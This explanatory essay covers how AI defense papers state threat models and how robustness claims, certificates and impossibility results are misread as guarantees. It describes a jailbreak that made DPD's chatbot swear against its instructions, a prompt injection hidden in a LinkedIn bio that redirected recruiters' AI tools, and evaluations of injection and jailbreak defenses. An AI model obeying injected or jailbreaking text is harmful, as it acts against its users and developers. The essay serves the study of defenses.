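# Threat models in AI defense papers and how their claims are misread as guarantees

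## Threat models and the parts of a robustness claim

Someone who controls a machine-learning model's input, such as an image, a question or a web page, can often shape it so that the model gives a wrong answer or produces text that its developer meant to prevent. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defenses against them. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted between 2021 and July 2024.

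Researchers who propose a defense usually report a number, such as the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack. The number holds for an attacker with particular knowledge and particular limits on how they can alter the input. The description of that attacker is the threat model, and without it the number has no definite meaning.

### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong, usually within a fixed limit on how much they can change it. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, gives one from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He brightens some pixels in a picture of a 7 and darkens others. People still recognize the result as a 7, but a simple classifier labels it as a 0.

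A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a language model to make it produce something its developer meant to prevent. In January 2024 a customer of the parcel firm DPD, frustrated that its chatbot could not connect him with a person, got it to swear and to write a poem about its own uselessness. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, reports that the chatbot swore despite an instruction not to. DPD blamed an error after a system update, so it is unclear how well any safeguard was working that day.

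In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, and these make the model act against its user's intent. A software developer known as tmuxvim put such instructions into a LinkedIn profile. Tom's Hardware reported in *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* that recruiters' automated messages then arrived in mock Old English and addressed the developer as "My Lord". The recruiters were the users, and the developer typed nothing into their software, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Some writers, including NIST, use "prompt injection" more broadly and call the hidden kind "indirect". NIST traces many of these weaknesses to the way language-model applications pass data and instructions to the model through the same channel.

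A defense is any measure meant to make a model withstand attacks like these. Developers may train the model on altered inputs, clean up each input before the model processes it, or run a second model that screens the first model's inputs and outputs.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense and describes the attacker by their goals, knowledge and capabilities.

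Attackers have different goals. One may accept any wrong label, while another wants a particular one, for example to make a car's software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A malware author wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless and has no use for the reverse error. Forcing a particular label is harder than causing a mistake of any kind, so a defender who reports a success rate only against attackers who need a particular label makes a weaker claim than one who reports the same rate against attackers who accept any error.

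Researchers mostly use two labels for what an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its architecture and its weights (the numbers set by training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that earlier papers used these labels for slightly different threat models, and instead lists the separate items an attacker may know or have access to: architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, any randomness in the running model, and whether the attacker may send queries and sees full scores or only the top label. The paper's white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the defense and the distribution of the random draws, but not their values. NIST's white-box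 attacker also has the training data, so two papers can both claim white-box robustness but assume different attackers.

Carlini and colleagues insist that defenders assume the attacker knows how the defense works, whatever else the attacker lacks. This is known in security engineering as Kerckhoffs' principle, after a work published in 1883. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. A defender of a model may likewise keep something small secret, provided that it is easy to replace after a leak and that nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by comparing actual outputs with expected ones.

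An attacker who knows everything is the worst case and can do whatever a less informed attacker can. Robustness against a fully informed attacker therefore implies robustness against a less informed one, but not the reverse. This is a reason to test against fully informed attackers even though NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and a defender might object that most real attackers see only the public interface.

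A threat model has to limit what the attacker can do, because no defense survives an attacker without limits. Such an attacker could flip bits in the stored weights, plant a backdoor in the model, or repaint the picture until it really does show something else. The robustness claim depends heavily on which acts the threat model rules out. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computing effort. They argue that if an attacker needs one second to fool one system and ten seconds to fool another, the second system is no more robust than the first. For images, the usual limit is on the size of the change.

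### What ε measures

The Greek letter ε (epsilon) stands for the largest alteration the attacker may make. In MNIST each pixel has a brightness from 0.0 (black) to 1.0 (white), and the most common bound is 0.3. The attacker may brighten a black pixel to 0.3 at most and darken a white pixel to 0.7 at most, and may do this to every pixel at once. Mathematicians call the underlying measure the max-norm, or ℓ∞ ("L-infinity"): the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′ is the largest change to any single pixel. The limit is then

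max over pixels i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε.

Another common measure, ℓ2, is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If every pixel changes by 0.3, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.3 and the ℓ2 distance is 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 could turn one black pixel fully white, which an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 forbids, but could not change every pixel equally by more than about 0.036. Because the two measures permit different changes, a value of ε can't be interpreted without knowing which measure it uses.

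ε also cannot be arbitrarily large. Carlini works through the case of ε = 0.5. Every possible pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-gray, so an attacker with that budget can replace any digit with the same gray square. No defense can then tell which of the ten digits the image originally showed, so none can be right more than about one time in ten.

The limit assumes that a small change does not alter what the picture shows. This keeps the mathematics clean but does not describe attackers very well. NIST recounts a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by calculating fine pixel changes. A crop can easily change many pixels by much more than any small ε. Carlini and colleagues concede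 that threat models of this type are highly limited. They defend them as an exercise with a definite answer, and add that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. That is a good reason to take failures under these threat models seriously, but much less reason to rely on successes.

### One claim, taken apart

Athalye and colleagues illustrate a complete claim with this example: the defended model reaches 90% accuracy when the attacker's distortion stays within ε = 0.031 in ℓ∞ and the attacker has full white-box access. The bound corresponds to 8/256, or eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. A reader cannot infer any part of the claim from the others.

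If the claim leaves out white-box access, 90% accuracy at ℓ∞ ε = 0.031 could equally describe a test in which the attacker had never heard of the defense. Carlini and colleagues call a defense's success against such an attacker a bare minimum, not a sign that it will survive later attacks.

If the claim also omits the 0.031 limit, a reader cannot tell whether 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ distortion is routine, impressive or a mistake. At a limit of zero, this is ordinary accuracy without an attack, and undefended models can reach 90%. The standard classifier that Athalye and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, reached 95%. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, so 90% accuracy is impossible.

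Without ℓ∞, the claim is only that the model has 90% accuracy under small distortions, and the reader has to guess what "small" means. It might mean a faint change everywhere, a strong change in a few places, or a slight rotation. The guess matters because a model trained only on ℓ∞ adversarial examples gains limited robustness under other measures.

Without the 90%, the claim is only that the model is accurate under attack or, in the usual phrase, robust. Athalye and colleagues attacked nine published defenses and could not overturn the claims made for two of them. One of those two still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at ε = 0.031, and the other classified 15% correctly at ε = 0.015. An author could call either model robust without contradicting any measurement.

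Even the full sentence omits the dataset, which matters because MNIST is far easier to defend than CIFAR-10, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many classes, is far harder. In the slides for a talk on the same work, Athalye and colleagues include the dataset in their list of questions for a threat model, and their sample claim specifies it: 90% accuracy on ImageNet against a white-box attacker whose ℓ2 distortion is less than 5. The 2018 sentence also omits which version of the system the figure describes and how hard anyone tried to lower that figure. It does not specify whether the 90% comes from attacks that somebody ran or from a certificate, which is a proof that no input within the stated distance changes the model's answer. The threat model, system version, data, metric and test effort together define the scope of a claim.

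### The general form

Claims of this kind share one skeleton:

For every attacker in set A, system S on data D keeps property P to degree M.

In the 2018 sentence, A is the set of attackers with white-box access who change no pixel by more than 0.031. S is the defended classifier, P is giving the correct label, and M is 90%. The sentence does not specify D. Test effort, meaning how thoroughly someone searched A before reporting M, has no letter because it is part of the evidence.

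The word "every" makes the claim hard to establish. For an image classifier, M is the robust accuracy, and an image counts toward it only if the model correctly labels every permitted alteration of that image. A single mislabeled alteration is enough to disqualify the image, and random sampling will not reliably find it. Carlini and colleagues take a system that fails one time in a billion and note that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately. Enlarging A can only lower M or leave it unchanged, so a claim about one set of attackers also covers any smaller set inside it, but not attackers outside it.

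Philosophers have arrived at much the same structure. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that a claim of robustness has four parts, even though everyday speech uses "robust" to describe a single thing, such as a reliable coffee machine. The parts are a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of permitted changes, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. The right tolerance depends on the use, and they would allow much less for software that supports clinical decisions than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on the robustness requirements in the EU's AI Act, turns this structure into two questions for assessors: robustness of what, and robustness to what.

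Freiesleben and Grote measure the change from a starting point, whereas the 2018 sentence gives only a level. A model that falls from 99% to 90% under attack therefore satisfies the same claim as one that scores 90% with or without an attacker, even though only the first loses accuracy under attack. This is one reason to ask for a model's accuracy both with and without an attacker, as Carlini and colleagues do.

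Language models fit this form less well. P becomes something like "produces no harmful text", and authors usually report M through the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal. A is harder to specify because text has no agreed counterpart to ε. Authors have to describe the permitted attacks in words, and their descriptions differ widely. For example, the jailbreak defense *DoubtProbe* (2026) covers prompts that a user types directly into a text-only model, in a black-box setting. It expressly excludes attacks through images, tampering with the training data, and prompt injection through documents or tools. *AISA* (2026), another jailbreak defense, counts as a jailbreak any user prompt that elicits harmful or policy-violating content, and defines the defender's goal as a safe result for any such prompt.

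The wider definition is a statement of aim, even if it sounds like better protection. No finite test could establish it, because A now contains every harmful prompt that anyone might write. The narrower definition gives testers a set they can at least begin to search, but it offers nothing to a company whose assistant reads incoming mail.

### "Secure" without an attacker

Whether a system is secure depends on who is in A, so calling it secure without specifying A leaves the claim incomplete. Almost any working classifier is secure if A contains only people who leave the input alone, but none is secure if A contains people who can change the input without limit, because they can replace any picture with any other.

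According to Carlini and colleagues, a defense proposal without a threat model is often either unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable. An author who has named no attacker can answer every successful attack by saying the defense was never meant to stop it, so no experiment counts against the claim. A critic can also take "robust" to cover all attackers and easily refute the claim. In both cases, the dispute is about attackers the paper never specified.

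Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can show an arbitrary system to be secure, since even a long record without incident is compatible with a flaw that nobody has found yet. He had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but few people would take that as proof that such passwords are safe. Formal proof does not remove the difficulty either, because anyone who proves a system secure must first assume what an attacker can and cannot do, and those assumptions are equivalent to A.

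Naming A has a drawback, which Herley also identifies. People want security to mean that nothing bad happens, but a defender can only check whether a system meets a list of stated goals. An attacker who does something not on the list can cause harm while the system still meets every goal, so a precise claim always covers less than its readers want.

### Three ways a claim can go wrong

A defense claim is false within its scope when some attacker in A can push the system below M. Carlini found a clear example in a paper at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. The paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.5, but at that bound an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, which caps every model's accuracy at 10%.

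A claim can be true but of little practical use if A leaves out the attackers people actually face. Even a perfect guarantee against tiny pixel changes would have done little for the phishing detector, because its attackers cropped and blurred images.

Readers can also misinterpret a sound claim with a sensible scope by dropping one of its conditions. For example, a manager might see a good result for prompts that users type and conclude that the assistant is safe to use on web pages, even though the researchers never claimed this.

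Each of the three faults requires different evidence. A critic can show that a claim is false with one successful attack from inside A. To show that a scope is of little use, the critic needs facts about who attacks such systems and how, since the defense may pass every test in the paper. To detect a reading that is too wide, someone has to compare what the paper says with what the reader took from it. More than one fault can apply to the same paper.

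## Measured robustness and proved robustness

Researchers can support a robustness figure by attacking the system and reporting how often it held up, or by proving that no permitted attack succeeds. Both methods produce a percentage, but testing can overstate robustness because it may miss attacks that would succeed, while proof can understate it because a system may withstand every permitted attack even when no one can prove it.

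### What a failed attack shows

Suppose a tester alters 100 images, each by at most some limit ε, and gets a classifier to mislabel 40 of them. The classifier is not robust on those 40. The other 60 may include images with a harmful alteration within ε that the tester missed. True robust accuracy on the 100 images is therefore at most 60%, and a better attack could lower that bound but not raise it.

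If someone proves that the model correctly labels every permitted alteration of 35 of these images, its true robustness on them is at least 35%, whatever attacks anyone invents later. The other 25 images survived one attack, but nobody knows whether they would survive a different one. A measured result is therefore an upper bound on robustness, and a certified result is a lower bound. Both bounds apply to the tested images, and extending them to other images adds sampling error.

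Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found no adversarial example.

An exact calculation would close the gap between the bounds, but it is rarely feasible. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, note that finding the distance from an input to the nearest point where a neural network changes its answer is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. Most certification methods are therefore conservative and may fail to certify an input even when no harmful alteration exists. This means a low certified figure can result from a weak proof method, even if the model is robust. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which certifies the removal of skills from small networks, attributes the wide gaps between its certified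 and attacked results to the weakness of its proof method.

Some robustness scores are quick estimates of the smallest change to an input that would change the model's answer. Such an estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the size of that change, and Chen and Liu point out that it is not a certificate.

### How smoothing produces a certificate

Randomized smoothing provides certificates for networks too large for exact methods. Earlier researchers proposed it, and Cohen and colleagues proved the largest radius it can certify.

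The method builds a second classifier g from an ordinary classifier f. To label an input x, g makes many copies of x, adds noise to each, passes them all to f and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise for each pixel value is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up, B.

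When an attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ too. If the ℓ2 length ‖δ‖ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f's votes cannot change much. The proof gives an upper bound on that change.

Since it uses no information about f beyond pA and pB, it has to allow for the least favorable f. That is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which gives label A to everything on the side that the cloud is moving away from. Only the position along δ then matters, and the problem reduces to a single bell curve. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. The boundary of A lies Φ⁻¹(pA) standard deviations from x. The shift brings the cloud's center ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer to it, so the probability of A falls at worst to

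Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

By the same argument, the probability of B rises at most to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).

Label A keeps its lead as long as the first expression is larger than the second. Because Φ always increases, it is enough to compare what stands inside the brackets, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius:

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

For example, if σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so r is about 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. No alteration with an ℓ2 length below 0.64 changes g's label for this input. This holds regardless of how the attacker searches, what they know or how much computing power they have, which no test can establish.

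The result applies to g, so a company that deploys f without the noise has no certificate. Cohen and colleagues also show that r is the largest radius that pA and pB alone can guarantee, because for any alteration longer than r, some f with the same two probabilities would let the label change. A particular network may still be robust well beyond r.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and use a cautious lower limit, which leaves each certificate with at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If f returns A for 90,000 of the copies, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks only from 0.64 to about 0.63. Large radii are harder to certify, and a radius of 4σ would take roughly 100,000 copies even if f returned A for every one.

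Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. g can use far fewer copies for everyday predictions, but it abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker can make it abstain often with alterations slightly smaller than the certified radius, so the certificate rules out a different label but doesn't ensure that the user gets an answer.

### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

The radius of 0.64 is an ℓ2 distance, but many papers on color images use the ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. As in the MNIST example, changing each of d values by ε moves an image an ℓ2 distance of ε√d, so these changes all stay within a radius r only if ε is below r/√d.

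A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. The radius of 0.64 therefore covers ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.0116, or 2.9/255. For a 224 × 224 color image, d = 150,528 and √d is about 388. The same radius then covers changes of only up to about 0.4/255, less than half of one brightness level, and both limits are well below 8/255.

The table shows the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues after this conversion. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the given value.

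| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | ℓ∞ equivalent at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.3/255 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.7/255 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy without an attack, so the top row puts true robust accuracy at radius 0.5 between 49% and 67%. In the bottom row, the certificates cover only 12% of the images, and only up to a quarter of the customary ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. They do not show whether attacks at 8/255 succeed, but a reader who sees "certified" without the name of the distance measure could easily assume that they do.

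### A stable answer can be wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. They accept the mathematics and start their argument from what the certified radius measures.

The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label. Papers usually describe it as a distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is the same thing only if the model's current label is correct. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5 and pB = 0.25, the smoothing formula gives every input a radius of about 0.34. All of these certificates are valid, even though the classifier is right only one time in ten if there are ten equally common classes.

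A model's answer can be stable but wrong. Researchers avoid this problem in their own tests because they have the correct labels and count only the images the model labels correctly. A company running the model on new inputs has no such labels, so it can learn that an answer is stable but not that it is right.

Attacked inputs can also receive certificates. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) showed this with altered images that looked natural, which certified classifiers mislabeled but still gave large certified radii. The alterations were large in ℓp norm, so the attack did not disprove any certificate. Each altered image's certificate correctly guaranteed that the classifier would give the same wrong label to every image within the radius.

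Cullen and colleagues correctly conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input, but a deployer can sometimes use one to rule out that an attack changed the model's answer. Suppose attackers cannot change an input by more than ε, and an input arrives with a certified radius larger than ε. The original input must then lie within that radius, so the model would have given it the same label. This reasoning fails if an attacker can exceed ε or make another kind of change, such as a rotation, and the deployer usually cannot tell from the input whether that has happened. The certificate is still true in such cases, so the objection to certificates is that the threat model they cover may matter little in practice.

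Certificates may also help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports an attack that used them to find the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the alteration by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would hinder outsiders, but a white-box attacker can run the certification procedure themselves.

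Their last premise is that a deployer who believes a model has a guarantee against adversarial examples may see no need for other security measures, which would result in what they call "security theater". They support this by pointing to the words "certified" and "guarantee" and to differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what published statistics reveal about individuals. They warn that guarantees in that field can turn into advertising. They name no deployer who dropped a safeguard because of a certificate, so this premise is a plausible prediction.

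### Two objections to the argument

Cullen and colleagues grant the objection that partial protection is better than none, but reply that the way researchers present certificates makes complacency likely. A certificate leaves a deployer worse off only if it leads them to give up something that protected them more, and Cullen and colleagues estimate neither the protection gained nor the protection lost. A high score in an ordinary test could also make people complacent, so they also need evidence that the word "guarantee" has a stronger effect. Their reply is a good argument for careful wording, but it does not show that people should avoid certified models.

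They also consider the objection that certificates are still meant for technical readers, and that wider use can wait for later work. They answer that technical readers need to know the limits too, and that less technical readers will come later. The abstract of Cohen and colleagues' paper partly supports the objection, because it states the dataset, distance measure, limit and accuracy in one sentence that a specialist has little excuse for misreading.

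But certificates are already aimed at other readers. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) offers a certification scheme for AI regulation and calls its certificate an "ex-ante safety guarantee", meaning one that exists before deployment. The same passage limits the guarantee to a stated operating domain, and the paper excludes behavior on data from outside the expected distribution. The wording is careful, but a regulator could remember only "safety guarantee" and forget the condition it depends on. Cullen and colleagues have the better case on this objection.

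### Certificates for language models

*Bounding the Black Box* certifies that the probability of failure across a domain stays below a set value. This guarantee is weaker than a certificate for every input within some distance of a given input, because an attacker can keep sending the rare inputs that fail.

Other recent work uses the language of certification for averages. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies a limit on how many attacks a language model misses when it screens prompts. The guarantee holds if future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration data. The paper acknowledges that the certificate can become invalid if the mix of attacks changes, and that it does not cover adaptive adversaries. It presents its jailbreak test as a diagnostic and claims no guarantee from the result.

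*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) lists the gap between marginal and instance-wise guarantees as one of its limitations. A marginal guarantee limits the average error over many inputs. That average can be below 5% even if the defense fails on every prompt of a type that is rare in the data, and an attacker can send only prompts of that type.

Guarantees based on distance can fail to cover even a one-word change to text. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, replacing a single token (a word or part of a word) is a change about 324 times the size of the certified region. The paper therefore claims robustness only to small continuous changes, not to edited prompts.

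### A proved boundary beside a measured defense

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, proves one property of a system, measures another, and reports them separately. The system is meant to withstand prompt injection. Each input arrives on a channel with a fixed level of trust. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents, and then web pages and tool output. A program outside the model, called the monitor, decides which operation to run and whether to allow any external action. It bases these decisions on the channel an input came from and ignores any claims of authority in the text.

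Because there are finitely many trust levels, Shkolnikov could check the monitor's rules exhaustively. In 8,729 configurations, no low-trust input changed the operation or authorized an action, and a short lemma extends the result to longer chains of inputs. The proof holds however the language model behaves, but it assumes that the operator, the party that labels the channels, the monitor and the component that carries out actions are all uncompromised.

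To keep injections from affecting what the model writes, the system strips commands from untrusted text and labels what remains. Shkolnikov can only measure how well this works. On a static test with fresh material, the share of injections the system resisted rose from 27% without the defense to 94% with it. Against adaptive attackers, the figure was 87%, but that test had only 30 scenarios per type of attacker. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 95% and overlaps with the interval for the static test, so the results can't show how much adaptation helped the attackers. Better attacks could lower both figures, and Shkolnikov asks other researchers to try them.

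Some of the failures were trivial, such as replying with a haiku when asked to summarize the relationship between two characters. Others could matter more. When Shkolnikov planted plausible false facts in the source material, the system kept them out of its answer 82% of the time with the defense and 67% without it, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. The monitor controls only the system's own actions, so it does not protect a person who reads a false figure in the answer and acts on it. The abstract reports that the proved boundary held "unconditionally" under adaptive testing, but that word applies only to the boundary, and only while the trusted components are sound.

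### An impossibility theorem and its limits

A proof can also set a limit on defenses. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They give each prompt x a score f(x) for how far the model's response departs from acceptable behavior, and count a response as safe if the score is below a threshold τ. They then prove that no wrapper D can have all of these properties at once:

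- D is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- D preserves utility, so it leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- D is complete, so every prompt is safe after rewriting.

The theorem applies when the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it has no gaps, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

A simple case shows why it holds. Let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let the score be f(x) = x, and let the threshold be τ = 0.5. Prompts below 0.5 are safe, so the wrapper must leave them unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. The score there is 0.5, which is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete.

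The result needs all of its conditions. A wrapper that sends every number from 0.5 upward to 0 leaves safe prompts alone and makes everything else safe, but it jumps at 0.5. A hard blocklist is discontinuous in the same way. A wrapper that replaces every prompt with the same safe one is continuous and complete, but useless. If 0 and 1 are the only prompts, the wrapper can send 1 to 0.

Real prompts are sequences of separate tokens, so they resemble the last case more than the number line. Bhatt and colleagues address this by fitting continuous functions through observed scores and by proving a separate theorem for finite sets. Under that theorem, a wrapper that is complete and preserves utility must turn at least two different prompts into the same one, which they note is simply how such a defense works. Complete protection is therefore possible if the wrapper discards some information about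 the original prompt, a much milder result than the word "trilemma" suggests.

Even in the continuous version, the guaranteed failure lies exactly at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues say the theorem is "true but harmless" if the model politely refuses at that point. They also prove that a region of clearly unsafe prompts can remain unsafe after passing through the wrapper, but only where the score rises steeply enough compared with the wrapper's effect.

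Their experiments illustrate both the theorem and its limits. They scored GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid of prompt types, and 66 of the 82 cells they filled were unsafe. A smooth simulated wrapper left all three cells where the theorem predicted failure unsafe. With simulated discontinuous wrappers, the number of unsafe cells fell from 66 to zero as the wrappers were allowed to move prompts further. This was a calculation on a grid, not a test of a working product, but it shows that complete protection is possible there when the wrapper doesn't have to be continuous.

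Bhatt and colleagues had a proof assistant check about 360 theorems, so the mathematics is not in doubt, but it is still unclear how many real defenses meet the theorems' conditions. Bhatt and colleagues list many that do not, including safety training, output filters and human review, and warn that readers could take the results to mean that defending language models is futile. The paper's subtitle, about why defense wrappers fail, includes none of the conditions. Reading either a certificate or this theorem too broadly may lead someone to drop other protections, because they seem unnecessary in the first case and hopeless in the second.

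### The dispute over "provable security"

Cryptographers had a similar argument two decades ago. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2004) argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics had limited relevance to the security of cryptographic systems and often produced misleading papers. Some researchers thought the article did not belong in the *Journal of Cryptology*. In *Editor's Note*, Maurer (2007) explained that the journal was publishing it as a position paper, a new category.

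In a later overview, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) object to the word "proof" because it suggests complete certainty to outsiders and discourages them from examining the reasoning. They prefer "argument". They still see proofs as useful, since proofs can rule out whole classes of attack and let testers concentrate on the rest. But they say that authors often neglect the next step, telling practitioners exactly what the theorem says.

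In 2009 Lindell published a proof of security for the way two Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key. In 2018 Biham and Neumann found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations and gave the attacker the key a quarter of the time. The proof described a version in which the devices checked all of each value they exchanged, but real devices checked only one of its two coordinates. In the terms used for AI defenses, the proof was about a different system S from the one in use.

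Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, replied to the original article by fiercely defending rigorous analysis. He argued that designers cannot rely on intuition, because an attacker will do what the designer did not expect. Yet he disliked the term "provable security" and traced past failures to poor definitions of security. One such definition required only that an attacker be unable to recover the secret key, so a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted would satisfy it. The constant classifier of Cullen and colleagues likewise meets the formal requirement without providing any protection.

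The two sides disagreed about the value of proofs but agreed that it depends on the statement proved. Goldreich also held that a designer may legitimately assume limits on attackers' computing power, but not on their strategy. A smoothing certificate does the opposite, allowing unlimited computing power but assuming that the attacker stays within r. An attacker who crops or blurs an image has no reason to do so.

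## When an attack refutes a claim and when it falls outside it

An attacker who crops an image may fool a certified classifier without disproving its certificate. Measured claims are limited in a similar way, and Carlini and colleagues say that people who publish attacks should test a defense under the threat model its authors stated. If those authors claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of length 1.5 or less, only a successful attack within that limit can refute the claim. A critic might instead fool the system with ℓ∞ changes smaller than 0.1. Carlini and colleagues consider this kind of out-of-scope attack important and useful research, because it shows that the system may have limited use in practice. But they don't count it as a break, since the defense's authors never claimed to withstand such changes.

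A critic has to measure every altered image by the distance used in the original claim, even if the attack was designed around a different one. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 2.8, well over the claim's limit of 1.5. Changing only 200 of them by 0.1 moves it about 1.41, so that image is within both the critic's limit and the claim's, and a successful attack using it would refute the claim.

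Herley distinguishes between meeting stated goals and avoiding harm. This explains why a break refutes the claim that the system withstands the attackers in A, while an attacker who "steps outside" the model, in Herley's phrase, refutes only the suggestion that withstanding A was enough to prevent harm.

An attack can violate a guarantee as readers understand it and still fall outside the theorem that was proved. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, recalls the first proof that an industrial-strength operating-system kernel, seL4, protects confidential information under a given policy. The kernel had 8,700 lines of code and the proof had 200,000. Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to run a program, appeared four years later. Böhme writes that Spectre violated the kernel's confidentiality guarantee. That is correct if the guarantee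 was that secrets stay secret, but Spectre did not refute the theorem, which did not require running time to be independent of secrets.

Böhme also points out that a threat model includes some attacks, explicitly excludes others, and omits still others because nobody thought of them. Carlini and colleagues' rule works well for a numerical limit, since anyone can check whether an image exceeds it. It helps less when authors describe the attacker in words and never mention the attack that later succeeds. It seems fair to count such an omission against the authors, who could have stated the exclusion.

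### An attack that left its bound by accident

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a classifier that takes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its internal layers. They reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, under the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported an adaptive attack that cut the defense's accuracy to nearly zero.

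*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes how Fort tried to reproduce that result, got inconsistent numbers, and found the reason in the attackers' code. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each limited to a change of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The largest change from the original was 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255 after twenty. That is about 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than the 0.5 needed to turn every picture gray, so an attack with the full 160/255 could in principle defeat any classifier. Because the attack exceeded the 8/255 limit, its near-zero result did not refute any of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's claims.

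Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake within days. Their group then joined three researchers who had tested the defense independently to publish a corrected report, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained the defense with its released code and first ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks not designed for this defense. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Their corrected adaptive attacks, now held to 8/255, lowered these figures to 11% and 14%.

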